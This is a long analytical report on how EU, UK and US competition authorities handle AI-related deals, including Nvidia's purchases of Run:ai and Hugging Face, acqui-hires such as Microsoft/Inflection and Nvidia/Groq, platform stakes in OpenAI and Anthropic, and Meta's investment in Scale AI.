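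The sensitivity of the information also mattered. A competitor that learns about an unreleased chip can change its own product before the launch. Google may find it easier to win a retailer's business if it knows how the retailer has set up its databases on Amazon's cloud, but it would not learn from this what Amazon will sell next year. The Commission's decision would have been harder if Amazon and Microsoft had needed to show Wiz their services well before release so that its software would support them. The Commission found no such problem, though its announcement does not say whether it looked at this specifically.

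The Commission applied the same EU test to both deals, but it opened an in-depth investigation into Nvidia's proposed acquisition of Arm and cleared Google's acquisition of Wiz in the first phase. It could reach these different outcomes without believing that Google was more trustworthy than Nvidia, because Wiz's customers could leave if Google misused their confidential information, while most of Arm's customers could not easily leave if Nvidia did.

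## Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and Hugging Face

After the Arm deal collapsed, Nvidia bought smaller companies whose software helps people use AI chips. In April 2024 it agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, for a reported $700 million. In September 2026 it agreed to pay up to $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open AI models. Neither company makes chips, but critics fear that Nvidia could use both to disadvantage rival chipmakers.

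### What Run:ai's software does

Suppose a company that develops AI gives 50 GPUs to each of two teams. One team's GPUs may sit idle overnight while the other team's jobs wait in a queue. Run:ai's "orchestration" software pools all 100 GPUs and assigns jobs to them, so either team can use the other's idle GPUs until the other team returns.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition* points out that Nvidia had two opposite reasons to buy Run:ai. The company's software helps customers get more out of each chip, which makes Nvidia's products more attractive but also means customers need fewer chips. Nvidia might therefore have wanted to distribute the software more widely or to discontinue it. Lawyers call buying a company to discontinue its product a killer acquisition.

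Nvidia said it would make Run:ai's software open source, according to Silicon Republic's *Nvidia to make Run:ai open source following acquisition* (2025). That statement is inconsistent with a plan to suppress the software. In April 2025, Nvidia published the scheduling engine under an open licence but kept selling the full product.

### How a deal this small reached Brussels

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai fell below the EU's turnover thresholds and Italy's ordinary ones because Run:ai had negligible revenue. It reached the European Commission through Article 22, the referral rule also used for Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks. The EU's highest court had already narrowed that rule by then.

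The court's judgment concerned Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail, a company developing a blood test for cancer that had no sales in Europe. No member state could review the purchase under its own law, but the Commission invited referrals, took the case and prohibited the deal in 2022. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had lacked the power to do this. The Reuters journalist Foo notes that the Commission is not even allowed to encourage such referrals.

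The judgment left room for countries with call-in powers. Italy introduced its power in 2022, and Wolters Kluwer lists three conditions for using it:

- No more than six months have passed since the companies completed the deal.
- The companies meet one of Italy's two national turnover thresholds, or have worldwide turnover above €5 billion.
- The Italian authority sees concrete risks to competition in Italy, taking into account the effects on small innovative companies.

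A buyer as large as Nvidia always meets the turnover condition, so the decision depends mostly on the third. Under guidance from February 2024, the authority can consider a start-up's research and competitive potential even if the start-up sells nothing in Italy.

The Italian authority called in the Run:ai deal and asked the Commission to take it over on 30 September 2024, less than four weeks after the Illumina judgment. The Commission accepted on 31 October. Nvidia then had to notify the purchase and wait for a decision. Weil's *Catch me if you can* lists eight national authorities with such call-in powers: those of Italy, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden.

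### Why the Commission cleared it

Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete, so the Commission looked at whether Nvidia could use Run:ai's software to protect its position in chips. The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a paper for the OECD, describes a theory of harm in two steps. First, Nvidia would make its GPUs work badly with other companies' orchestration software, so customers who needed its chips would move to Run:ai. Second, Nvidia would make Run:ai work badly with competing GPUs, so those customers could not easily add chips from a rival such as AMD.

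According to EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, the Commission found that Nvidia probably dominated the world market for data-centre GPUs but could not shut out Run:ai's competitors, because the tools that connect GPUs to orchestration software were widely available and many were open source. Those competitors confirmed this, which is good evidence because they had the most to lose if Nvidia could shut them out. The concern was also weak because Run:ai did not have a significant share of its own market, and customers could buy similar software or write their own. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December 2024, at the end of the short first phase of its review.

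Ten days earlier, in ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), nine civil-society groups had asked for a full investigation. They compared Run:ai with CUDA, Nvidia's own software for programming its GPUs, which does not work with competing chips. A customer that builds its systems around CUDA has to redo much of that work to leave Nvidia, and the groups expected Run:ai to add another layer of software to the same package. They also warned that Nvidia could restrict open-source software once customers depended on it.

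The CUDA comparison is only partly convincing, because programmers write their code for CUDA, while orchestration software manages programs that are already written and is usually easier to replace. The warning about open source is fair for future versions, but users can keep and modify any version already released under a permissive licence.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments*, Run:ai supported only Nvidia's GPUs before the deal, so Nvidia had no support for rival chips to remove. The purchase could still have hurt customers, because an independent Run:ai might have added support for AMD's chips and made it easier to mix suppliers. Notebookcheck reports that Run:ai hoped open-sourcing its software would extend it beyond Nvidia.

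Neither the Commission nor the nine groups made an argument about data. Orchestration software records which jobs a customer runs and how busy the customer's chips are, but Run:ai's records covered only Nvidia's chips, so they didn't show how rivals' chips performed.

### Nvidia's court challenge

Nvidia received clearance but still sued on 10 January 2025. It wants the court to annul the Commission's decision of 31 October 2024 to accept Italy's referral. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025) sets out Nvidia's two arguments.

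Nvidia's first argument is that the Commission breached the Illumina judgment. It calls Italy's call-in power loosely defined and discretionary, and objects that the authority uses it after the event. A company can check a turnover threshold before it signs a deal, but it cannot know whether an official will later see a "concrete risk". The Commission can reply that Illumina barred referrals only from countries with no power to review a deal, and Italy had that power. The ruling's wording seems to favour the Commission, but its reasoning helps Nvidia more, because the court gave great weight to whether companies can predict who will review their mergers.

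Nvidia also argues that Italy acted too late. A country has 15 working days to request a referral, counted from the notification or, if the deal needs none, from when the deal was "made known" to it. Nvidia had announced the purchase in April, five months before Italy's request, so the outcome may depend on which event started that period. If Nvidia wins on this point alone, authorities would keep their call-in powers but would have to use them sooner.

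As of 8 December 2026, the ruling was due on 16 December. Nvidia brought the case in the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, although Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, names the European Court of Justice. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Nvidia will keep Run:ai whatever the outcome, so the case matters mainly for later deals.

### What Hugging Face hosts

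Hugging Face hosts AI models much as a public code library hosts software. To release an open model, a developer uploads its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own computers, and adapt it. The site also hosts datasets and small applications for trying models in a browser. Companies can pay for private storage or for rented chips to run models.

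By October 2026, Hugging Face held more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and had over 18 million developers and 200,000 companies as users, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Many of the models are adapted from other people's work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Hugging Face's count of over 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open models.

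Nvidia signed the agreement to buy Hugging Face on 2 September 2026 and announced it the next day. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), citing Nvidia's filing, reports that about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to staff who stay. Bologa puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, so the shareholders would receive nearly 80 times that. Nvidia must expect most of the value to come from something other than the site's current sales. It could come from growth, from higher chip sales as open models spread, or from an advantage over other chipmakers. Only the last would be a competition problem.

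### What Nvidia could learn from the site

Owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia information about the site's users and control over how models reach them. These problems would need separate remedies, because Nvidia could still favour its own chips on the site after keeping the site's records from its chip business, and its engineers could still study the records even if it treated all chips equally.

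The datasets themselves matter little here, since most are public and rivals can download them too. The records that users leave behind are a different matter:

| Activity | What the public can see | What the owner could also see | Possible use for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of public models | Totals for each model | Which accounts or networks downloaded it, and when | Early signs of which kinds of model future chips must run well |
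| Private repositories | Nothing | File sizes, dates and, technically, the contents | Rivals' unreleased models, or their software for new chips |
| Models run on the site's rented chips | Very little | Which models customers run, on which chips, and how often they fail | Where rival chips are catching up |

Private repositories are the most sensitive data on Hugging Face. If AMD's engineers stored unfinished software for a new chip in one, Nvidia could learn more from that repository than from a year of download counts. Contracts normally forbid the host from looking at such files, as they do for cloud providers, and customers can move the files to their own servers fairly easily, which makes Hugging Face more like Wiz than Arm in this respect.

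Download records don't show what people do with a model after they copy it. A model with a million downloads may have few regular users, since automated test systems download the same files repeatedly. Nvidia also already learns a good deal about demand from its chip customers. The records would probably help it plan, but they don't seem to give it a lead that rivals could never overcome.

### Control of the channel

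The US Justice Department is reportedly asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). EconoTimes adds that officials asked how the deal might affect Hugging Face's competitors. The account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions.

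Nvidia could use Hugging Face to disadvantage rival chipmakers without removing any models. Hugging Face maintains widely used software for downloading and running models, and that software has to be adapted to run well on each type of chip. Nvidia could have every important new model ready for its own GPUs on release day and support AMD's or Google's chips a month later. It could also make its own chips the default when a customer rents computing power, or rank models tuned for its chips higher in searches.

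Nvidia has promised not to do this. It says the site will keep working with other chipmakers and cloud providers, and that nobody will need Nvidia's systems to use it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (December 2026) adds that the site would not favour Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. That last promise is the most valuable, because a site can be open to every chip and still serve one much better than the others, but it is also the hardest to check. If a model runs slowly on an AMD chip, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the chip is slow or whether Hugging Face's engineers spent less time on it. As with Google's promises about Wiz, no authority can enforce any of this as a merger remedy unless Nvidia makes formal commitments.

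#### Whether favouring its own chips would pay

The risk of losing Hugging Face's revenue would hardly deter Nvidia from favouritism. Suppose favouritism brought Nvidia an extra $400 million a year in chip profits. Even if every paying customer left the site, Nvidia would lose only $150 million in revenue.

The larger cost would be indirect. Nvidia presents Hugging Face as an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's, and it has a good commercial reason to want one. Thousands of companies that run open models need chips, and most, unlike Google and Amazon, cannot afford to design their own. Suppose the open models on the site account for $5 billion of Nvidia's annual profit. If favouritism drove developers away and cut that by 5%, Nvidia would lose another $250 million, and the $400 million gain would be gone. A 2% cut would still leave it with a substantial net gain.

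These figures are invented, but they show what an authority would need to estimate. Many developers who left Hugging Face would upload their models elsewhere and keep running them on Nvidia GPUs, which makes the 5% loss less likely. On the other hand, Nvidia already sells most AI chips, so it has fewer customers left to win over. Its main gain might be keeping competitors small, which is harder to measure than next year's sales.

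*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* suggests why a sincere promise of openness might not last. In its economic model, a company adapts an AI model for its customers and gains experience that makes staying with that AI model cheaper than switching. The AI model's developer sets its fee and openness with this in mind. If experience matters little, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and lets the company leave later. If it matters somewhat more, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and opens up again, though not completely, because experience now keeps the company from switching.

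Xu and colleagues studied developers of AI models, so their results apply to a chipmaker with a hosting site only by analogy. But programmers build up similar experience with CUDA. As long as that experience ties them to Nvidia's chips, Nvidia has little to lose by keeping Hugging Face neutral. If new tools made it easy to switch chips, Nvidia would at first be more tempted to favor its own chips on the site. Its promise of neutrality may therefore be least reliable when rival chips seriously threaten its business. Companies do change course on openness. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but did not release those of Muse Spark in 2026.

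#### How easily models could move

A developer can put the same model files on several sites at once. Alibaba runs a competitor to Hugging Face called ModelScope, and cloud companies have their own model catalogues. Many open licences also let a rival site copy a model without asking the author.

However, someone has to pay for the download traffic. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If 100,000 people download it and each gigabyte costs the host one cent, the bill is $140,000. That is a small sum for Alibaba but not for a university group, which can currently publish on Hugging Face for free.

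A rival could copy the files on Hugging Face more easily than it could change developers' habit of using the site. Many programs fetch models from Hugging Face by name, and developers search there first because other developers publish there. This is an ordinary network effect, of the kind that Hagiu and Wright consider stronger than most data effects. Each developer can leave easily but has little reason to leave before others do.

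Developers in mainland China have had difficulty reaching Hugging Face since 2023, and they manage with ModelScope and copies of the site. Chinese companies still publish their models on Hugging Face to reach users abroad. This is some evidence that a substitute can work when people have no choice, but that the main site remains valuable to anyone who wants a worldwide audience.

Hugging Face matters most to small developers of open models and to chipmakers who need those models to run well on their products. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little if Hugging Face treated them badly, because they sell their leading models through their own services and through cloud companies. An authority would therefore find Hugging Face far less important if it defined the market as the distribution of all AI models than if it looked only at open models.

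### Where the review stands

In late October the Justice Department was still asking questions. 方 reports that the department had not publicly issued a second request or moved to challenge the deal. Agencies do not usually announce second requests, so the department could have issued one privately. On 4 December Nvidia still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

The questions are part of a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that the investigation also covers Run:ai, a licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq, and the 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules jobs on supercomputers. Run:ai had little market power alone, but it makes sense to consider the purchases together because a company that makes the leading chips and owns two scheduling programs and the main site for open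 models has more ways to favour its own hardware than the Commission had to consider in 2024.

Bologa reports that European regulators are examining Nvidia's openness pledge, though the Commission is not known to have opened a formal merger case. Ten civil-society organisations have urged European authorities to investigate. They argue that if Nvidia steers open-source AI towards its own products, Europe could replace its dependence on a few model developers with dependence on one chipmaker. This argument can support a foreclosure case if someone shows how the steering would work. The organisations also appeal to Europe's "strategic autonomy", which is mainly an industrial-policy concern.

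The reported concern of American and European officials is therefore control of a channel. None is known to have objected to what Nvidia could learn from private repositories or download records. The American question about harm to rivals is broad enough to include confidential information, but press accounts do not mention such information.

It is unclear how the deal would come before the European Commission. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about €130 million, so it cannot meet the main EU threshold, and it would meet the alternative threshold only if more than three quarters of its sales were in the EU. Italy or another country with a call-in power could refer the deal, as Italy did with Run:ai, but the ruling on 16 December may prevent this. Nvidia could also ask the Commission for a single review, as Google did for Wiz, if at least three member states could examine the purchase.

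If the Commission lost, European authorities with call-in powers could still review the deal, each for its own country. Germany and Austria also have thresholds based on the price of a deal. The $12.93 billion price easily exceeds them, but they apply only if the target is active enough in the country. A referral from either country would not depend on a call-in power.

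## Licences, minority stakes and hired teams in place of a purchase

Nvidia must pass a merger review before it can take over Hugging Face. It did not have to wait for one in December 2025, when it licensed the technology of Groq, an AI chip designer, and hired its founder and several other executives. Groq remained a separate company, so formally there was no merger to review.

Large platforms have made deals with AI start-ups to license their technology, take minority stakes in them or hire their teams. These deals can give a platform much of what a purchase would, and authorities have struggled to decide which of them count as mergers.

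### How knowledge moves without a purchase

Some of an AI company's knowledge is written down in code, model weights and patents. The rest is in the heads of its staff, who know which experiments failed and why. A platform can get the written part through a licence and the rest by hiring the team. Hiring a company's key staff instead of buying the company, often with a licence as well, is called an acqui-hire.

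US notification rules cover purchases of voting shares and assets above certain values, which leaves several gaps.

| Arrangement | What the platform gains | Why it may need no US filing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive licence | The right to use code, models and patents | The owner keeps the technology and can license it to others |
| Hired team | Know-how and established ways of working | Employees are not assets that a company can sell |
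| Non-voting stake | A share of the profits, sometimes with access to information | The rules for share purchases cover voting shares |
| Cloud contract | Knowledge of how the start-up uses computing power | It is an ordinary sale of services |

The agencies can challenge an acquisition that nobody had to report, but only if they learn of it. Even then, it may be too late to restore competition, because no court can order engineers to return to their old employer.

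Several companies can use the same code or driving footage under non-exclusive licences, but an engineer normally works for one company at a time. When a platform hires a start-up's team, rivals may still be free to license the technology but unable to do much with it, because the people who understand it have left.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the agency's technology staff, lists three deals from 2024 in which a large platform hired an AI company's chief executive. Microsoft hired Inflection's in March, Amazon hired Adept's in June, and Google hired Character.AI's in August. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, and the executive it hired, Noam Shazeer, became one of three people leading work on its Gemini models.

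### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection, founded in 2022, developed foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. It also offered a free chatbot, Pi, designed as a friendly companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's employees. It had in fact hired almost the whole team.

Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, for a reported $620 million. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft said it had not wanted to buy the company outright, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi, Pi's users or another trademark.

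#### Why the CMA called it a merger

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains how hiring a team can count as a merger. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" stop being distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities and does not have to be a legal company.

A business is hard to distinguish from what the UK Supreme Court calls "bare assets". A firm that advertises fifty jobs and fills them one by one has only hired staff, but one that takes over a team of fifty in the middle of a project may have acquired part of a business. The CMA looks for "economic continuity", meaning that the old activity carries on under the new owner.

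Microsoft argued that there was none.

| Microsoft's argument | The CMA's answer |
|---|---|
| Employees resigned individually, and no offer depended on others accepting | Almost the whole team moved, and Microsoft made its offers only once Inflection had agreed to give up its claims |
| The licence only protected the new staff from lawsuits | It gave Microsoft all of Inflection's relevant technology as well as the people who understood it |
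| Inflection kept Pi and could still develop it | AI technology soon goes out of date without the team that built it |
| The staff now worked on Copilot | They were continuing Inflection's plans for consumer AI inside Microsoft |

The CMA's argument was stronger. Inflection needed a temporary agreement for its former employees, now at Microsoft, to help its new ones. A company that has lost only a few replaceable workers does not usually need that. The CMA added that a team with the relevant know-how could be an enterprise even without a licence.

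The deal still had to pass one of the UK's size tests. Inflection's turnover was too small, so the CMA used the share-of-supply test, which requires the two businesses to overlap and together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Using visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, it found a combined share of 60–70%, of which Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed at most 5 percentage points.

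That figure included ChatGPT, because the CMA treated OpenAI as part of Microsoft for this purpose. Copilot and Pi alone would probably have fallen short of 25%. The CMA's power to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection therefore seems to have depended on its view of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

#### Why the CMA cleared it

The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 after a first-phase review. Pi had very few UK users and had been unable to sustain any growth. Its models were about as capable as many competitors', and it stood out mainly for its emotional intelligence, which rivals told the CMA they could copy if customers wanted it. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had looked at its models found anything that made them more attractive than established alternatives.

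The CMA examined only whether Microsoft had removed a competitor in chatbots and foundation models. Know-how was central to its finding that there had been a merger, but it did not assess whether that know-how would give Microsoft a lead that others could not match. Its other findings suggest that it would not. If competitors could readily reproduce what Inflection's team had built, they could also obtain the knowledge that made the team useful to Microsoft.

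Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to examine the deal. They withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment of September 2024, because none of them could have reviewed the deal under national law, and the Commission took the matter no further.

### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic

When an investor leaves the team where it is, the question becomes how much control the investor has gained. Macfarlanes, a law firm, sets out three levels of control in UK law. The lowest is material influence, which can arise from a small stake if the investor can shape the company's strategy. Above it are de facto control, where the investor decides policy in practice, and legal control. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

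#### OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. The CMA began inquiring into the partnership in December 2023 (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). A month earlier, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back. Microsoft's part in his return suggested that it might have more power over OpenAI than its formal rights gave it.

In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the CMA has only four months to act once a completed merger becomes public, so it could reopen the matter only if Microsoft's control had increased. The CMA found that Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control, though TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes the CMA describing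 Microsoft's influence as "high".

A partnership can easily escape review as it grows, because the deadline for review can pass before the deal seems worth examining. In 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory with no chatbot, and few people would have thought Microsoft's investment worth examining. When the investment did obviously warrant review, the deadline had passed years earlier.

The relationship also changed during the inquiry, which lasted almost fifteen months. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, though it kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. The CMA said it had taken recent developments into account. It also warned that its decision was not a finding that "no competition concerns" arose, according to Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

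#### Anthropic

Google's investment in Anthropic failed an earlier step of the test. In November 2024, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Verdict reports that the CMA looked at Google's shares and consultation rights, and at its importance to Anthropic as a source of computing power, distribution and money. Weil says the CMA gave particular weight to the computing and distribution agreements not being exclusive. Amazon also backed Anthropic, which probably made it harder for Google to dictate terms.

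The CMA had ended its inquiry into Amazon's $4 billion partnership with Anthropic that September. In *CMA clears Amazon’s partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review*, the economist Hervé, whose team advised Amazon, attributes the outcome to the share-of-supply test. Anthropic's UK turnover was also below the £70 million that the other size test then required.

Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one party has a 33% share of supply and £350 million of turnover in the UK and the other has some UK connection. The parties' businesses no longer have to overlap. This test would have made it easier to review the Inflection deal, but it does not cover partnerships that fall short of material influence.

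None of these tests measures how much an investor learns about a start-up. An investor with no say over the start-up's strategy may still read its technical documents every week.

### What the partners could see

The FTC's staff studied the same three partnerships, using the agency's power to demand documents. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money went back to the investors because the start-ups had committed to spend billions on the investors' cloud services.

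All three investors were developing AI models that could compete with their partners'. The FTC found that the investors could get information that other companies could not. It withheld most of the names, and many of its findings are about "at least one" partnership, so the table does not describe all three partnerships.

| Information | What the documents showed | How an investor could use it |
|---|---|---|
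| Technical methods | Access to model specifications and development methods | To build its own models |
| Model outputs | One investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs | To improve its models at lower cost |
| Sales | One investor saw customer counts and weekly revenue trends | To learn which products were in demand |
| Computing needs | One expected a "crystal ball" showing what AI would need for years | To plan its chips and data centres |

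Partners also exchanged employees. One company called its engineers who worked inside the other firm "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Knowledge shared this way is harder to control than access to a database, a problem that also applied to the firewall Nvidia proposed for Arm.

At least one investor described its partnership as a bridge until its own models were competitive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work itself. In one document, a company noted the risk that investors would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

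These documents are stronger evidence than the predictions critics usually rely on, because the companies wrote them for their own use. They show that the investors wanted access to knowledge, among other things. The staff did not try to establish whether that access gave any investor a lasting lead, and the documents do not show that it did.

The start-ups also agreed to share the information and in return received benefits including computing power, at discounts sometimes much larger than the cloud companies advertised. Few other companies could have supplied computing on the same scale, which limited the start-ups' freedom to refuse.

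Amazon, Google and Microsoft also got information from start-ups with which they had no such deal. All three run platforms where customers can choose among models from many developers, and they can see which models are popular and what they are used for. At least one compared use of its own models with use of other developers' models and based business decisions on the comparison. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024, so Microsoft could see this information for many models besides OpenAI's.

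#### Why a small stake can be worse than full ownership

Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of a start-up. It uses what it learns there to launch a competing product, which earns it $100 million and costs the start-up $300 million. The cloud company bears $45 million of that loss through its stake and comes out $55 million ahead. If it owned the whole start-up, launching the product would leave it $200 million worse off, so it would not do so.

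An investor with a small stake can have more reason to use a start-up's information against it than a full owner would. If the investor used that information to build a competing product, customers might welcome the extra choice at first. The harm would come later, if start-ups shared less with their investors or put less money into ideas that an investor could copy. Contracts can forbid such use, but a start-up can enforce them only if it can detect a breach.

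#### The objection to the staff's analysis

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing what the documents showed but objected to the staff's discussion of possible effects on competition. He called that discussion speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". The staff's study covered only five companies and took less than a year.

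This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, and the staff said that judging the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. Ferguson still wrote that the FTC should make sure large platforms do not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further and said, according to the agency, that such partnerships can "reveal sensitive information" in ways that undermine fair competition.

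### Meta and Scale AI

The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors information about those start-ups. Meta's investment in Scale AI in June 2025 raised the possibility that Meta would learn about Scale's customers, many of which were Meta's rivals.

Meta's deal with Scale combined a minority stake with an acqui-hire. Scale supplies people who write and grade examples for training AI models. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in non-voting shares, which valued Scale at around $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with some colleagues to lead its work on advanced AI, and stayed on Scale's board.

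A data-labelling company can learn a lot about the models its customers are building that would be useful to their competitors. It receives the customers' instructions to graders, samples of their models' answers and a description of what a good answer looks like. If a developer suddenly orders 20,000 graded answers to tax questions, its model is probably weak at tax, or it is planning a product for accountants.

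Customers reacted within days. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with it that year but now planned to cut ties and was already talking to other suppliers. It also reported that Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, but said it had started doing so before the deal. In July, Scale cut about 14% of its staff.

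The response of Scale's customers is some of the best available evidence on whether customers can protect themselves. Large customers could, because competitors such as Surge AI and Turing offered similar services and each new labelling project can go to a different supplier. Scale's customers were in much the same position as Wiz's, and much better placed than Arm's. They acted before anyone had shown that Meta had misused their information, which supports the argument that fear of a leak can be enough to change customers' behaviour.

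Customers that left Scale protected only their future plans. Google could not take back what Scale's managers already knew about its models, and one of those managers now ran a competing AI project at Meta. Scale said it would stay independent and keep customers' information from Meta, and nobody has shown that it broke this promise. Information about model training also loses value quickly, perhaps within a year or two, so any advantage to Meta was probably temporary.

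The departures suggest that rivals' secrets were not Meta's main reason for the deal, since Meta could have predicted that the supply would end. Meta more likely wanted Wang and a secure source of training data. No competition authority is known to have challenged the investment.

### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. As part of a December 2025 deal, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq and hired its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer, Sunny Madra. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while Stan gives the more common figure of $20 billion.

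Groq had been valued at about $7 billion, according to 许 in *规避反垄断审查？*. Nvidia therefore paid 2.4 to 2.9 times the value of the entire company for a licence that Groq could also sell to others. Buyers often pay a premium, but this price suggests Nvidia was getting most of what an owner would want.

#### The Justice Department's inquiry

The US Justice Department began looking into the deal soon after Nvidia announced it, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that officials were examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. The FTC reportedly examined the same question about Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024, and is not known to have brought a case.

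Under US rules, the agencies must disregard any device that companies use to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal, but that substance is hard to show. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that antitrust law is mostly concerned with who controls a company, and a licence that Groq can also grant to others leaves Groq in control of itself. Groq still exists and runs a cloud service, but Stanciuc adds that all of this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

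The CMA's approach to Inflection would probably have helped the US government here. In August 2026 Nvidia announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX, according to a headline on the news site Wallstreetcn. When a buyer sells the next generation of a start-up's product under the start-up's name, there is a good case for economic continuity. But that is a British test, and American officials would have to persuade an American court to apply similar reasoning.

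Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal a "prime example" of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and helping consumers. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia chose a licence over a purchase. One possible innocent explanation is that Nvidia wanted chip designs and engineers but not a cloud business that competes with its own customers.

Reuters says that the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. The maximum fine for failing to notify was about $53,000 a day in 2025, or about $19 million for a full year. That is roughly 0.1% of the price, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company of Nvidia's size. A long review that delayed an important chip by a year could easily have cost Nvidia more than the fine.

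The inquiry had no known outcome as of early December 2026. Stan mentioned it in late October but reported no new developments. According to 许, people familiar with the inquiry said the department might conclude that Nvidia did nothing wrong. The case is politically awkward because one of Groq's investors is 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

Nvidia has apparently not been deterred. Wallstreetcn reported in August that Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion to license the models of Poolside, another AI start-up, invest $1 billion in the company and hire more than a hundred of its employees.

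Groq matters to the information-monopoly concern mainly because of its engineers' know-how. Nvidia hired people who had built a different kind of AI chip, and another chipmaker that licensed the same designs would have to work without them. Nvidia did not gain a large dataset or information about rivals' plans. An authority could make the simpler objection that Nvidia had weakened a competitor, without having to estimate the value of what the engineers knew.

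### The proposal that Google sell its AI stakes

The Justice Department once tried to deal with minority stakes directly, through a monopoly case rather than merger review. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the department proposed, among other remedies, making Google sell its interests in AI companies, including Anthropic. Chatbots were starting to answer questions that people used to type into a search engine, and officials did not want Google to have influence over companies that might replace it.

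Anthropic objected that losing Google as an investor would harm the company. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI stakes, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field. It asked instead that Google notify officials before making new AI investments.

Court documents reported that month showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat. A sale would have ended Google's financial interest, but it might not have reduced what Google could learn. Much of the information described in the FTC's study came from supplying computing power and selling models through a cloud platform, and Google could have continued both without owning shares. A quick sale might also have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money, because investors would have been offered a large block of its existing shares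 at the same time.

### Whether these deals fund competition or hollow it out

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre sceptical of stricter antitrust enforcement, told the CMA in 2024 that such partnerships help start-ups raise money and reach more customers. It warned that keeping large platforms out of AI could protect the companies already leading it. Founders and investors may also be less willing to start or fund companies if they can't later sell them.

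Anthropic and OpenAI are strong evidence for the first part of this argument. Training leading models costs billions of dollars, and both companies used money and computing power from large platforms to become serious competitors to those platforms. Without such deals, there would probably be fewer leading AI developers.

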